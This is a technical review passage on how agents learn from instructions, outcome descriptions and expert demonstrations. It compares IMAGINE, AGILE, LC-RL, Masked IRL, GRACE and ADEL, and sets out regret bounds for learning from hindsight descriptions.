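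Counting declaratives also overstates how often parents act like IMAGINE's partner. "This is a submarine" is a declarative, but it names a toy rather than reporting something the child has done. The closest category in Zhao and colleagues' study is talk about actions and events that have just happened, which was much rarer than talk about the present in all three groups. Mothers commented on what their infants were doing ("Are you taking them out?"), but usually during the action. The partner's sentences also have an unusual form. *A construction based analysis of child directed speech* (Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Tomasello, 2003) found that only about 15% of the utterances of twelve English-speaking mothers had the subject-verb-object form of "you grasped the red cat".

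The claim about rewards has better support. Zhao and colleagues found that directives were frequent in every group, while judgements of the infant's behaviour, including praise, were infrequent, so most directives can't have led to spoken praise. A smile or a hug might also work as a reward, and a count of utterances would miss it. Parents seem to give many instructions without grading the results as a coded test does. A partner modelled on them would mix orders, questions and comments, and neither IMAGINE nor a standard instruction-follower allows for that mix.

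### Steering an agent and judging it

The choice between descriptions and instructions depends more on what an agent's builder knows in advance than on what parents do. Descriptions don't require a list of possible tasks, so they suit a new robot or an unfamiliar room, but they give the partner little control over what the agent learns. If IMAGINE's agent spread its roughly 96,000 episodes evenly over the 192 goals its partner can describe, it would attempt each one about 500 times. Someone who only wanted it to pick up the red cat would have to wait while it practised the other 191 goals, although some of that practice would help with the red cat.

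An instruction directs the agent's effort to the wanted task from the start, but somebody then has to judge the result. Even perfect judgments may not be enough. In the seven-object room, the agent nearly always failed without advice, even though its coded test made no errors.

Instructions and descriptions therefore work well together. A partner can give the agent instructions and, when it falls short, describe what it did, as in ACTRCE. GANGSTR's success with a mix of goals from the partner and the agent also suggests that the combination works. If nobody can write code to test whether the agent followed an instruction, a classifier trained on descriptions can judge this instead. The classifier's mistakes then carry over to the agent, and they are most common for sentences the partner has never used.

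For a few known tasks whose results a program can check, writing the tests and giving instructions is probably better. Describing outcomes becomes worthwhile when people can recognise a result but can't say in advance which results are possible or write code to detect them.

### Where current agents get their success signal

General-purpose robot policies in 2025 and 2026 usually learn first by imitation. People steer a robot through tasks and label each recording with an instruction, and a model learns to produce the same actions from the camera images and the instruction. This stage needs no separate reward because whoever selected the recordings judged that they show the task done properly.

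Reinforcement learning, which developers often add afterwards, does need a reward signal. In simulation, the signal can still come from a coded test that reads the positions of objects, much as in the Doom room. A real kitchen has no such list, so a person or a trained model has to look at the result and judge whether the task was done. Judging this by sight is much harder, and Lee and colleagues found vision-language models unreliable at it.

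Language models that follow instructions learn from a similar mixture of signals. They usually learn first from written examples of good responses. For open-ended requests, developers then commonly train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its scores as the reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests.

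These automatic checks are the successors of the coded tests of 2017 to 2019, and like them, they work only when a program can verify the result. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but it can't check whether an instruction like "make this easier to read" has been followed, so the reward has to come from people's judgements or from a model that has learned to predict them.

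## How reward learning from expert data differs

When no program can check whether an agent has followed an instruction, an expert can supply examples of what following it looks like. AGILE (2018) and LC-RL (2019) both learn a reward function from expert data. AGILE needs only finished results, each paired with an instruction it satisfies, while LC-RL needs full demonstrations that include every step the expert took.

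### AGILE: examples of finished goals

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples) on a five-by-five grid, where an agent picks up coloured blocks and puts them down. A small grammar generates 990 instructions, each describing a relation between blocks, such as a red circle immediately above a blue square. The expert data pair instructions with pictures of grids that satisfy them, but do not show how the blocks got there.

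Each pair therefore combines a sentence with a state of which it is true, just as an outcome description does. In IMAGINE, the partner describes states that the agent has brought about itself, while AGILE's expert supplies successes that the agent can't yet produce. This lets AGILE start learning what a hard instruction means from the beginning of training, but somebody has to find or build the examples.

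AGILE's success classifier is called a discriminator. It takes an instruction $c$ and a state $s$ and outputs $D_\phi(c,s)$, the estimated probability that the state satisfies the instruction. It learns by minimising

$$L_D(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[-\log(1 - D_\phi(c,s))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log D_\phi(c,g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the expert dataset, and $\mathcal{B}$ is a store of states that the agent has recently visited, each paired with the instruction it was following. The first term penalises high scores for the agent's states, so all of them count as failures. The second penalises low scores for the expert's goal states $g$. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step where the score exceeds 0.5. The method is called adversarial because the policy is trained to reach states that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's,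 while the discriminator is trained to tell them apart.

### Why a better policy spoils the negatives

Xu and Denil's objection to treating a learner's own attempts as failures applies here. As the agent improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction but are still stored as negative examples. The discriminator then learns to reject these states, so the policy loses its reward for reaching them and performance falls.

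The loss shows when a particular state is at risk. If $d(s)$ is how common a state is among the expert's examples for an instruction, and $b(s)$ is how common it is among the agent's recorded states, the score that minimises the loss is

$$D(s) = \frac{d(s)}{d(s) + b(s)}$$

Suppose half of the agent's states satisfy the instruction. If the agent reached the possible goal states in the same proportions as the expert's examples, each goal state would score 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the agent would still be rewarded. But agents tend to return to the goal states that are quickest to reach. A goal state that is three times as common among the agent's successes as among the expert's examples scores 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4, and the agent no longer gets a reward for reaching it.

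Bahdanau and colleagues address this by ranking the agent's states by the discriminator's scores and discarding the highest-scored ones as probable successes. They got the best results by discarding 75%, so the discriminator has to score 512 states to get 128 negatives. Discarding so many is reasonable because an episode lasts 30 steps and continues after the agent succeeds. An agent that finishes in eight steps and stays put spends about 73% of the episode in a goal state.

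Near misses also score high, so the rule discards them too. For instance, a red circle diagonally above a blue square would be a useful example of what "immediately above" excludes. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and recommend tuning the percentage for each task.

IMAGINE avoids the problem as long as its partner describes every outcome the agent achieves, because each new success then gets a positive label. If the partner omits some outcomes, IMAGINE's negative examples become less reliable in much the same way as AGILE's.

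### What AGILE achieved

AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes when Bahdanau and colleagues discarded 75% of the agent's states. When they discarded fewer, training started faster, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. An agent trained on the true reward, with the extra task of predicting rewards, succeeded in 99.9% of episodes.

Without that exercise, the agent trained on the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE, even though AGILE's reward was at first quite inaccurate. During the first 20 million steps, its false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on how many states the rule discarded. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistakes helped because the agent collected easy rewards early and then faced a stricter standard as the discriminator improved, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, the benefit depends on the discriminator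 correcting its mistakes before the policy settles into exploiting them.

AGILE also needs a lot of examples. It reached 60% success with 8,000, or about eight per instruction, and its best result took about 130,000. That is similar in scale to the 96,000 or so episodes that IMAGINE's partner describes, although the two worlds are too different for a close comparison. A program generated all of AGILE's examples. A person making 130,000 at one minute each would need more than 2,000 hours. The discriminator did generalize beyond the instructions in its examples. When Bahdanau and colleagues held back 10% of the instructions, the agent did as well on those as on the others.

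A second task had no hand-written reward function. The agent had to arrange four blocks into shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake", and the 36 possible instructions had about 390 million correct results in total. AGILE trained on 100,000 of these, or about one in 3,900. Bahdanau and colleagues trained ten agents, picked the one that scored best by its own learned reward, and judged 200 of its results by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded 92% of the time when only the four blocks were on the grid, but only 24% of the time when four more of another colour were in the way.

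To test what happens when the world changes, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training. Most instructions involving a red square were still possible, for example by moving the other block, but the policy's success rate on them fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the discriminator and let the policy practise in the changed world with the discriminator's rewards, which raised the success rate to 69.3%.

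That is a modest recovery, a little over a third of what the agent had lost. The agent could recover because the discriminator evaluates only the finished arrangement. The blocks satisfy "a red square next to a blue circle" whichever one moved, so the reward function stayed valid when the old way of earning the reward no longer worked. IMAGINE's classifier should have the same advantage, since it also evaluates states and not actions.

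### LC-RL: working back from whole demonstrations

Fu and colleagues developed LC-RL (language-conditioned reward learning) in simulated houses. An agent receives a command, such as "go to the fruit bowl" or "move the pan to the living room", and four low-resolution images of its surroundings in which each pixel is labeled with an object type. There are 1,413 tasks in 76 houses. For each training task, the algorithm receives the command and ten demonstrations.

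Early inverse reinforcement learning methods searched for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this works poorly with real people, whose demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. LC-RL uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an exponential model in which the expert occasionally takes a worse route. If two routes differ by 1 in total reward, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely.

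In a world without chance events, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is $\exp\{r(\tau)\}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over every possible course of action. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(\tau) = r(\tau) - \log \sum_{\tau'} \exp\{r(\tau')\}$$

Raising this quantity means raising the reward along the demonstrated route and lowering it along routes that the current reward makes likely. Written in terms of individual states and actions, the direction in which to adjust the reward network's parameters $\theta$ is

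$$\sum_{s,a} \left(\rho^{D}(s,a) - \rho^{*}_{\theta}(s,a)\right) \nabla_{\theta}\, r_{\theta}(o(s), a, \ell)$$

where $o(s)$ is what the agent sees in state $s$ and $\ell$ is the command. The term $\rho^D$ is how often the expert is in a state and takes an action there, and $\rho^*_\theta$ is how often an optimal agent would do so under the current reward.

Suppose the command is "go to the fruit bowl". The expert spends 50% of its steps beside the bowl, but an agent that is optimal for the current reward would spend only 10% there. The difference is +0.4, so the reward beside the bowl goes up. If the expert spends 5% of its steps beside the sink and the optimal agent would spend 35%, the difference is −0.3, so the reward there goes down. Learning stops when the two patterns of behaviour match. LC-RL has no examples labelled as failures, so the places that the optimal agent would visit more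 often than the expert serve as negative examples.

The environment dynamics enter through $\rho^*_\theta$. Counting the expert's steps gives $\rho^D$, but LC-RL has to calculate $\rho^*_\theta$. It first works out the optimal policy $\pi$ from a complete model of the house, then follows that policy forward one step at a time:

$$\rho_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \rho_t(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

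Here the dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Both calculations require $T$, and the algorithm repeats them after each change to the reward. Fu and colleagues accepted this requirement so that errors in reinforcement learning would not obscure how well the agent learned the language. They point out that developers can often map the building in which a robot trains.

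Once trained, the reward network takes only images, an action and a command as input, so it can score behaviour in a house that nobody has mapped.

### How well LC-RL's reward transfers

Fu and colleagues compared LC-RL with several alternatives, using an exact solver to find the best behaviour under each learned reward except AGILE's, which they paired with a trial-and-error algorithm during training:

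| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in the same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions (cloning) | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL with an exact solver | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Network trained directly on the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

Cloning does badly because the network has to choose the correct turn at every corner from a command and a view, and the correct turns differ from house to house. A reward is easier to learn, since the network for "go to the fruit bowl" mostly has to detect fruit bowls. But the comparison also favours the learned rewards, because the solver plans a route using a full map of the new house, which the cloned policy doesn't have.

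GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which inspired AGILE, trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and uses its output as a reward. It does as well as LC-RL on training tasks but worse in new houses. Fu and colleagues expected this because what distinguishes an expert from a learner may not be what the expert was trying to achieve. AGILE's low scores are weaker evidence about learning from goal states, since its policy had to learn by trial and error while its reward was still changing, and it never solved the tasks that involved carrying an object.

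LC-RL also performed poorly when the agent had to learn by trial and error. When Fu and colleagues replaced the exact solver with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from experience without a model of the house, success fell to about 8% on all three sets of tasks. Success fell about as far for the network trained on the true reward, so inverse reinforcement learning did not cause most of the drop, which happened because the agent never came across the reward.

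Fu and colleagues then added a hint to the reward that guides the agent towards the goal. With this hint, the network trained on the true reward recovered to between 55% and 59%, but LC-RL reached only 13% to 15%. They attribute this to small spurious bumps in a reward inferred from demonstrations. An exact solver ignores the bumps because it takes the large reward at the goal into account, but a learner that has not yet found the goal climbs the nearest bump and stays there.

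Calculating the hint also required the dynamics. LC-RL's reward function does not need the dynamics after training, but in these experiments an agent could hardly use the function without them. IMAGINE does not require this change of method, because its agent learns by trial and error throughout.

The demonstrations in LC-RL came from a program that calculated the best route using a coded reward of 10 for completing the task, so somebody still had to write a test of success, as with the coded partners in LE2 and IMAGINE. A person could provide the demonstrations instead, but Fu and colleagues did not test how well LC-RL performs when demonstrations include a person's detours and hesitations.

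### Why several rewards fit the same demonstrations

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity about the reward that affects what an agent should do from ambiguity that doesn't. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, is harmless because the best behaviour stays the same. A reward that is equal everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so no observation can rule it out, but it also can't explain why an expert chose one action over another.

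Their example of a more serious ambiguity is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through it when that doesn't lengthen the path. The agent behaves the same way in this maze in either case. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how rewarding it is.

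Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even when an observer knows the dynamics and the expert's policy perfectly. They assume an expert who favours better actions without choosing them every time. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \bar{\pi}(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

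produces exactly the observed policy $\bar{\pi}$. The constant $\lambda$ measures how randomly the expert acts, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The numbers in $v$ turn out to be the total reward that the expert can expect from each state onwards, and behaviour does not reveal them. A world with 100 states leaves 100 numbers free.

Suppose an expert gripper carries water to a tree, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. For any reward that fits this behaviour, raising $v$ by 5 in every state where the gripper holds water gives a new reward. The new reward is 4.5 lower for picking the water up, 0.5 higher for each step of carrying it and 5 higher for letting it go. After discounting, these changes cancel over the whole trip, so the expert's behaviour fits both rewards equally well.

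*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such ambiguity is harmless if every candidate leads to the same best behaviour. In the example, this is true until the dynamics change. Suppose the water becomes slippery, so that only half of the gripper's attempts to pick it up succeed. The penalty of 4.5 now applies to every attempt, so the agent loses 9 on average before it collects the 5 once. If growing the tree is worth 1, the agent does better by leaving the water alone, so the learned reward now leads to the wrong behaviour even though it explained the expert's behaviour perfectly.

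A success classifier for "grow green tree" doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't penalize intermediate steps. It can still be wrong about what growing looks like, but an episode in which water sits beside an unchanged tree helps correct that. An expert who always delivers water successfully would not provide such an episode.

Cao and colleagues also show that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, remove the ambiguity by determining the reward up to a constant. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. A laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first cycles through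 the available versions of the environment, then requests demonstrations in the version where they should add the most information. It learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the calculations use the dynamics of each version.

### What demonstrations and descriptions each reveal

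In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied what people care about besides the result, using a task in which a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop in the way. Each simulated person might want the mug close to or far from the table, the laptop, or the person's body or face, and might care about its tilt. These options combine to give 242 different preferences.

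The description "You delivered the mug" is true whether the agent carried the coffee over the keyboard or around it. A demonstration shows which route the expert took, and a detour shows that the expert had a reason to take the longer one. A demonstration can also show a trade-off, as when Amin and Singh's agent settles for y once x is too far away. LC-RL's reward can represent such differences because it assigns a number to every step. IMAGINE's classifier gives every success the same 1, so it can't rank them. A partner could also describe manner ("you carried the mug around the laptop"), but the classifier would then need the whole path, and IMAGINE's compares only the starting state with the current one.

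A demonstration doesn't show which of its features mattered to the expert. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, the same path fits an expert who wants to stay near a person, one who wants to avoid a laptop, and one who just likes curves. They summarize the difference by saying that demonstrations show how to act, while language specifies what is important.

Descriptions also cover outcomes that no expert can produce. If nobody can steer the gripper well enough to feed a lion, nobody can demonstrate it, but anyone watching can describe it if the agent does it by luck. AGILE's requirements fall between those of demonstrations and descriptions. Its experts don't need to control the robot, since they could arrange the blocks by hand or label photographs of suitable arrangements, but they need to know in advance which results to look for.

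Demonstrations have a large advantage when an outcome is hard to reach by chance. In the house environments that Fu and colleagues used, an agent acting at random almost never completed a task. It would have taken a very long time to give a partner reason to say "you moved the vase to the living room", while ten demonstrations provided the information immediately.

### Recent methods still need an expert

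Language models have changed inverse reinforcement learning considerably since LC-RL, mostly by reducing the number of demonstrations. In *Masked IRL*, a language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state matter for it. For "stay away from the laptop", these are the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then adds a penalty whenever the reward changes in response to a number that should not matter:

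$$\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\, \left| r_\theta(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r_\theta(s \mid \ell) \right|$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to that number. This discourages the network from explaining a detour by something that merely happened to be nearby. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than LC-RL.

When the instruction is just "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right answer in 76.4% of cases. Two experts guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The gap between the chosen paths and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller for Masked IRL than for LC-RL. Masked IRL estimates what an optimal agent would do from a sample of possible paths, so it avoids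 LC-RL's most restrictive requirement, which is solving the environment exactly.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses language to help extend a reward learned from expert demonstrations to new objects. A robot shown a coffee cup being kept away from a laptop might learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant that liquids should stay away from electronics. A language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary behaviour and describes the person's intention in words. When a new object appears, the model uses this description to decide which familiar object to treat it as. The reward itself still comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations, so the method still needs an expert.

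*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) reduces the amount of expert data the most. A language model reads a few expert recordings and writes candidate reward functions as programs. The system tests how well each program separates the expert's states from those of an untrained agent, and the model then revises the better programs using the states they misclassified. In BabyAI, a grid world with instructions, eight expert recordings per task were enough. An agent trained on many tasks at once succeeded 92% of the time with the written reward, 95% with the true reward and 31% with GAIL, which had 2,000 expert recordings per task.

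GRACE's negatives in BabyAI come from an untrained agent that rarely succeeds, so they contain few of the hidden successes that caused problems for AGILE. GRACE also doesn't require known dynamics, and people can read and check the finished program, unlike LC-RL's network. But GRACE works best when the state is a short list of meaningful numbers, and Sapora and colleagues expect neural networks to remain better for images. The 2026 survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* also warns that if the variables available to such a program leave out something important, the reward can be precise and still misaligned with what people intended.

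These three methods largely remove the need for exact dynamics, but they still start from expert behaviour. IMAGINE doesn't use expert behaviour, and neither does ACTRCE, which relies on a coded test instead. The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What the learner receives | What judges success | Where negatives come from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-followers with a coded reward | An instruction before each attempt | A hand-written test | The test returns 0 | Someone can write a test for every instruction |
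| ACTRCE | An instruction before, advice after | A hand-written test | The test, and a teacher who names an unachieved goal | A teacher can name achieved and unachieved goals |
| AGILE | Instructions paired with expert goal states | A discriminator trained on those pairs | The agent's own states, minus the highest-scored 75% | Experts can supply many goal states, and the remaining states are mostly failures |
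| LC-RL | Commands with ten demonstrations per task | A reward inferred from the demonstrations | States that an optimal agent would visit more often than the expert | The expert acts nearly optimally, and the dynamics are known in training |
| IMAGINE | Descriptions after each attempt | A classifier trained on the descriptions | Known goals that the partner did not mention | The partner is accurate and exhaustive, and the agent reaches outcomes worth describing |

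## What can be proved about learning from descriptions

The experiments with LE2 and IMAGINE show how many episodes an agent needed in one small world, but not how many descriptions it would need in another or whether descriptions alone would be enough there. Dipendra Misra, Aldo Pacchiano and Robert Schapire studied these questions mathematically in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*. They proved that learning can take impractically long when an agent's possible responses have nothing in common, but that the number of responses doesn't matter when a few known features determine how the partner describes them.

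### Success as the probability of a description

Learning in this setting runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the agent receives a context $s_t$, such as the layout of a house, and an instruction $x_t$, such as "go to the kitchen". It produces a response $y_t$, which can be a single action or a whole path. The partner then describes this response in one sentence, worded as the instruction it would have suited. If the agent ended up in the bathroom, the sentence might be "go to the bathroom". The agent never receives a reward or sees a correct response.

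To score the agent, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire define a hidden reward:

$$r_t = P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)$$

This is the probability that the partner, after watching the response, would describe it with the instruction the agent had received. The agent can't observe this number, because it hears one sentence per round and not the partner's probabilities. Regret adds up how far the agent falls short of the best available response:

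$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_{y} P(x_t \mid y, s_t) - P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)\right)$$

If the reward were the logarithm of the probability, a single response that the partner would never describe in the required way would make the regret infinite. The reward is therefore the probability itself, although the logarithm might seem more natural.

Under this definition, success depends on what the partner chooses to mention. Suppose the instruction is "open the left drawer". If a robot only opens the drawer, the partner might say so 90% of the time. If it also knocks a cup off the desk, the partner might mention the cup 70% of the time and the drawer only 25%. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.25, even though the drawer is equally open. Most people would want the broken cup penalised, but a robot that opened the drawer and then put out a fire would lose just as much, because the penalty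 depends on how noticeable the other event is, not on whether it does harm.

The best response to a vague instruction such as "grasp a red thing" may be to grasp something red that the partner can't identify, because a partner who recognises a red cat will usually call it a red cat rather than a red thing.

These effects arise because the partner says only one sentence. The probabilities of all possible sentences therefore add up to 1, so one sentence can become more likely only if others become less likely. A partner who lists everything, as IMAGINE's does, would mention the open drawer whatever else had happened, so success would again mean that the sentence is true.

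### A world that hides the right response

Let $K$ be the number of possible responses. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire proved that, for any learning algorithm, there is a world in which

$$\text{Reg}(T) \geq \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{8}$$

with probability at least $1/(4e)$, or about 9%. The theorem applies from 22 responses and 434 rounds upwards, and the worlds in the proof also need at least four rounds per response, since otherwise some of their probabilities would exceed 1.

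Each of these worlds has one context and two equally common instructions, A and B. The partner describes every response except one special response as A or B with equal probability. It describes the special response as A with probability $1/2 + \sqrt{K/T}$. The agent should therefore choose the special response when the instruction is A and any other response when it is B.

With 10,000 responses and 1,000,000 rounds, $\sqrt{K/T}$ is 0.1, so the partner describes the special response as A 60% of the time. Every wrong choice costs 0.1. The theorem gives a regret of at least

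$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000}}{8} = 12{,}500$$

which corresponds to 125,000 wrong choices, or one round in eight. An agent that learned nothing and always chose the same ordinary response would have a regret of about 50,000.

A million rounds sounds like plenty, but it allows only 100 tries per response if the agent divides them equally. The special response should then get the description A about 60 times. By chance, so will about 280 of the 9,999 ordinary ones, each getting it 60 times or more. A cleverer agent would drop unpromising responses early, but the theorem covers that strategy too. The proof starts from a world with no special response, where at least half of the responses get no more than 200 tries each on average, whatever the agent's strategy. Making one of these neglected responses special changes only the descriptions of that response, so the agent has little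 evidence that anything is different. (The proof drops some constant factors along the way, so the growth with $\sqrt{KT}$ is more dependable than the exact figures of 1/8 and 9%.)

When a response is a sequence of actions, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. With four actions, there are about a million sequences of 10 steps and about a trillion of 20. The agent in ACTRCE's Doom room had three actions and up to 30 steps, which allows about $2 \times 10^{14}$ sequences. By the theorem, an agent can't reliably keep its average loss below 0.01 per round in every world unless it gets more than about 156 rounds per possible response. For the Doom room, that would be about $3 \times 10^{16}$ rounds.

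IMAGINE's agent had even more possible movements and learned in about 96,000 episodes, so its world can't be like the ones in the proof. In Playground, similar movements usually have similar results, so a description of one movement helps predict the results of many others. In the proof's worlds, 100 descriptions of one response reveal almost nothing about the next response.

### Responses with features in common

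For their positive result, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire assume that a short list of $d$ numbers summarises everything about a response that affects how the partner describes it:

$$P(x \mid y, s) = f^*(x)^{\top} g^*(y, s)$$

Here $g^*$ turns a response and its context into a list of $d$ numbers, $f^*$ turns a sentence into another list of $d$ numbers, and the probability is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. This is a low-rank assumption because the full table of probabilities for every sentence and response can be computed from these short lists.

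For example, suppose two numbers represent a path, one for how kitchen-like its destination is and one for how hallway-like. A path has the numbers (0.9, 0.1), and the sentence "go to the kitchen" has (0.7, 0.1). The probability that the partner uses this sentence to describe the path is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. For a path with (0.2, 0.8), the probability is 0.22. The agent has to learn only the sentence's two numbers, and a description of any path helps it learn them.

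Their algorithm, LORIL, knows $g^*$ from the start and learns $f^*$. In each round, it finds the version of $f^*$ that makes all the partner's past descriptions most probable. It then scores every possible response and chooses the one with the highest total:

$$\text{total}(y) = \hat{P}_t(x_t \mid y, s_t) + \text{bonus}_t(y)$$

The first term is the estimated probability that the partner would describe the response with the instruction. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which is large when the agent has rarely tried responses with similar features. If the agent keeps trying responses with the same features, the bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries, so after 100 tries it is about a tenth of what it was after one.

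The bonus is big enough that, with high probability, the total is never below the true value. When LORIL chooses a poor response, it does so because the response's bonus was large, and the loss in that round is at most twice the bonus. Trying the response then reduces the bonus for everything similar. Adding up the bonuses over all rounds gives a regret that, apart from logarithmic factors, grows no faster than

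$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\log|\mathcal{F}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate versions of $f^*$. The number of responses, $K$, doesn't appear. Four times as many rounds only double the bound on the total regret, so the bound on the average loss per round halves.

This is a strong result, but the designer has to supply $g^*$, which means knowing in advance which features of behaviour affect what people say. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire suggest using a pretrained network, and leave a sharper analysis of the case where the agent must learn $g^*$ to future work. The size of the language can also matter, because $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ grows in proportion to the number of sentences if the agent has to learn the numbers for each sentence separately. The bound limits the number of rounds, not the amount of computation. LORIL has to find the best of all $K$ responses in every round, which is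 impractical for long sequences of actions without some shortcut.

They tested LORIL in two simulations. In the first, they generated a partner's probabilities at random so that the low-rank assumption held exactly, and LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method. In the second, the agent had to pick the image that matched an instruction about an object's type and colour, using features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The low-rank assumption didn't hold there, but LORIL still had 4.8% less regret than the next best method. These gains are small and come from three and five runs respectively, and they acknowledge that the tasks didn't require much exploration. Neither task involved sequences of actions, the setting where the lower bound is most discouraging.

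### ADEL: learning from descriptions without a reward function

Three years earlier, a group that included Misra and Schapire had trained agents on sequences of actions in much the same setting. Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, introduced an algorithm called ADEL, which learns no reward function at all. It stores each attempt with the partner's description and trains the policy to repeat those actions when it receives the description as a request. The reasoning is Bayes' rule. For an attempt $e$ and a description $d$,

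$$P(e \mid d) \propto P(e)\, P(d \mid e)$$

The partner provides samples from $P(d \mid e)$, but the agent must still produce attempts in the right proportions, $P(e)$. At first, ADEL takes a share of its attempts from a separate exploratory policy. This policy can learn from example paths that nobody has described, or it can be a program that generates plausible ones, such as paths through a house without collisions or loops. The share falls during training, and the agent increasingly uses its own attempts to follow the requests. If most requests concern the kitchen, more of these attempts end near the kitchen, and the descriptions become more useful.

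ADEL learns only from what the partner says and infers nothing from what the partner leaves out, so the descriptions don't have to be exhaustive. But it needs a new description for every attempt, so it can't practise alone as IMAGINE's agent does.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In one, the agent navigated through photographs of real houses by following written directions and had to stop within three metres of the goal. In the other, it edited words in response to requests such as "replace all n with c" by writing a regular expression, a compact code for patterns in text. They compared ADEL with an agent that received the correct action for every state it visited and another that received only a reward for success.

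| Feedback | Navigation: success | Navigation: responses needed | Word editing: success | Word editing: responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions (ADEL) | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Reward for success | 20.5% | Target not reached | 0% | Target not reached |

"Responses needed" is the number of teacher responses before the agent reached 30% success in navigation or 85% in word editing, on examples kept out of training. ADEL performed nearly as well as learning from demonstrations but needed five to nine times as much feedback. At 30 seconds each, 406,000 descriptions would take a person about 3,400 hours.

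Without its exploratory policy, ADEL's success rate was 0% in navigation and 0.2% in word editing. With only the exploratory policy, it was 29.4% and 55.7%, compared with 32.0% and 88.0% for a mixture. The agent therefore needed some idea of what a sensible attempt looks like, as well as descriptions.

Word editing also shows how a true description can mislead an agent about its own actions. If the agent turns "embolden" into "emboldec", the partner could say "replace all n with c" or "replace the last letter with c". Both descriptions fit the result, but only one matches the expression the agent wrote. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by showing the simulated partner several edited words at once. If "now" becomes "cow", for example, only "replace all n with c" fits, because the last letter hasn't changed.

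The partner in these experiments was a program trained on human-written requests. It compared each attempt with the correct one, an advantage that a person describing the attempts might lack. If the two were close enough, it returned a request that a person had written for the correct attempt. A coded test of success therefore helped determine the partner's descriptions, though the agent never received the test's result.

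Nguyen and colleagues also proved that a version of ADEL converges when each attempt is a single action. Let $P^*$ be the mix of actions that a perfect agent would take across all requests and $P_n$ the mix that ADEL takes in its $n$th period of training. After $t$ periods,

$$\left\| P^* - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{n=1}^{t} P_n \right\|_2 \leq \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|A|}{t}}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how well the partner's descriptions distinguish them. The logarithm makes the number of actions almost irrelevant, which seems to contradict the lower bound. It doesn't, because the theorem assumes that the agent learns perfectly from each period's descriptions and puts no limit on how many it needs. It also requires $\sigma_{\min}$ to be above zero. In the worlds behind the lower bound, the partner describes all the ordinary responses in the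 same way, so this condition fails.

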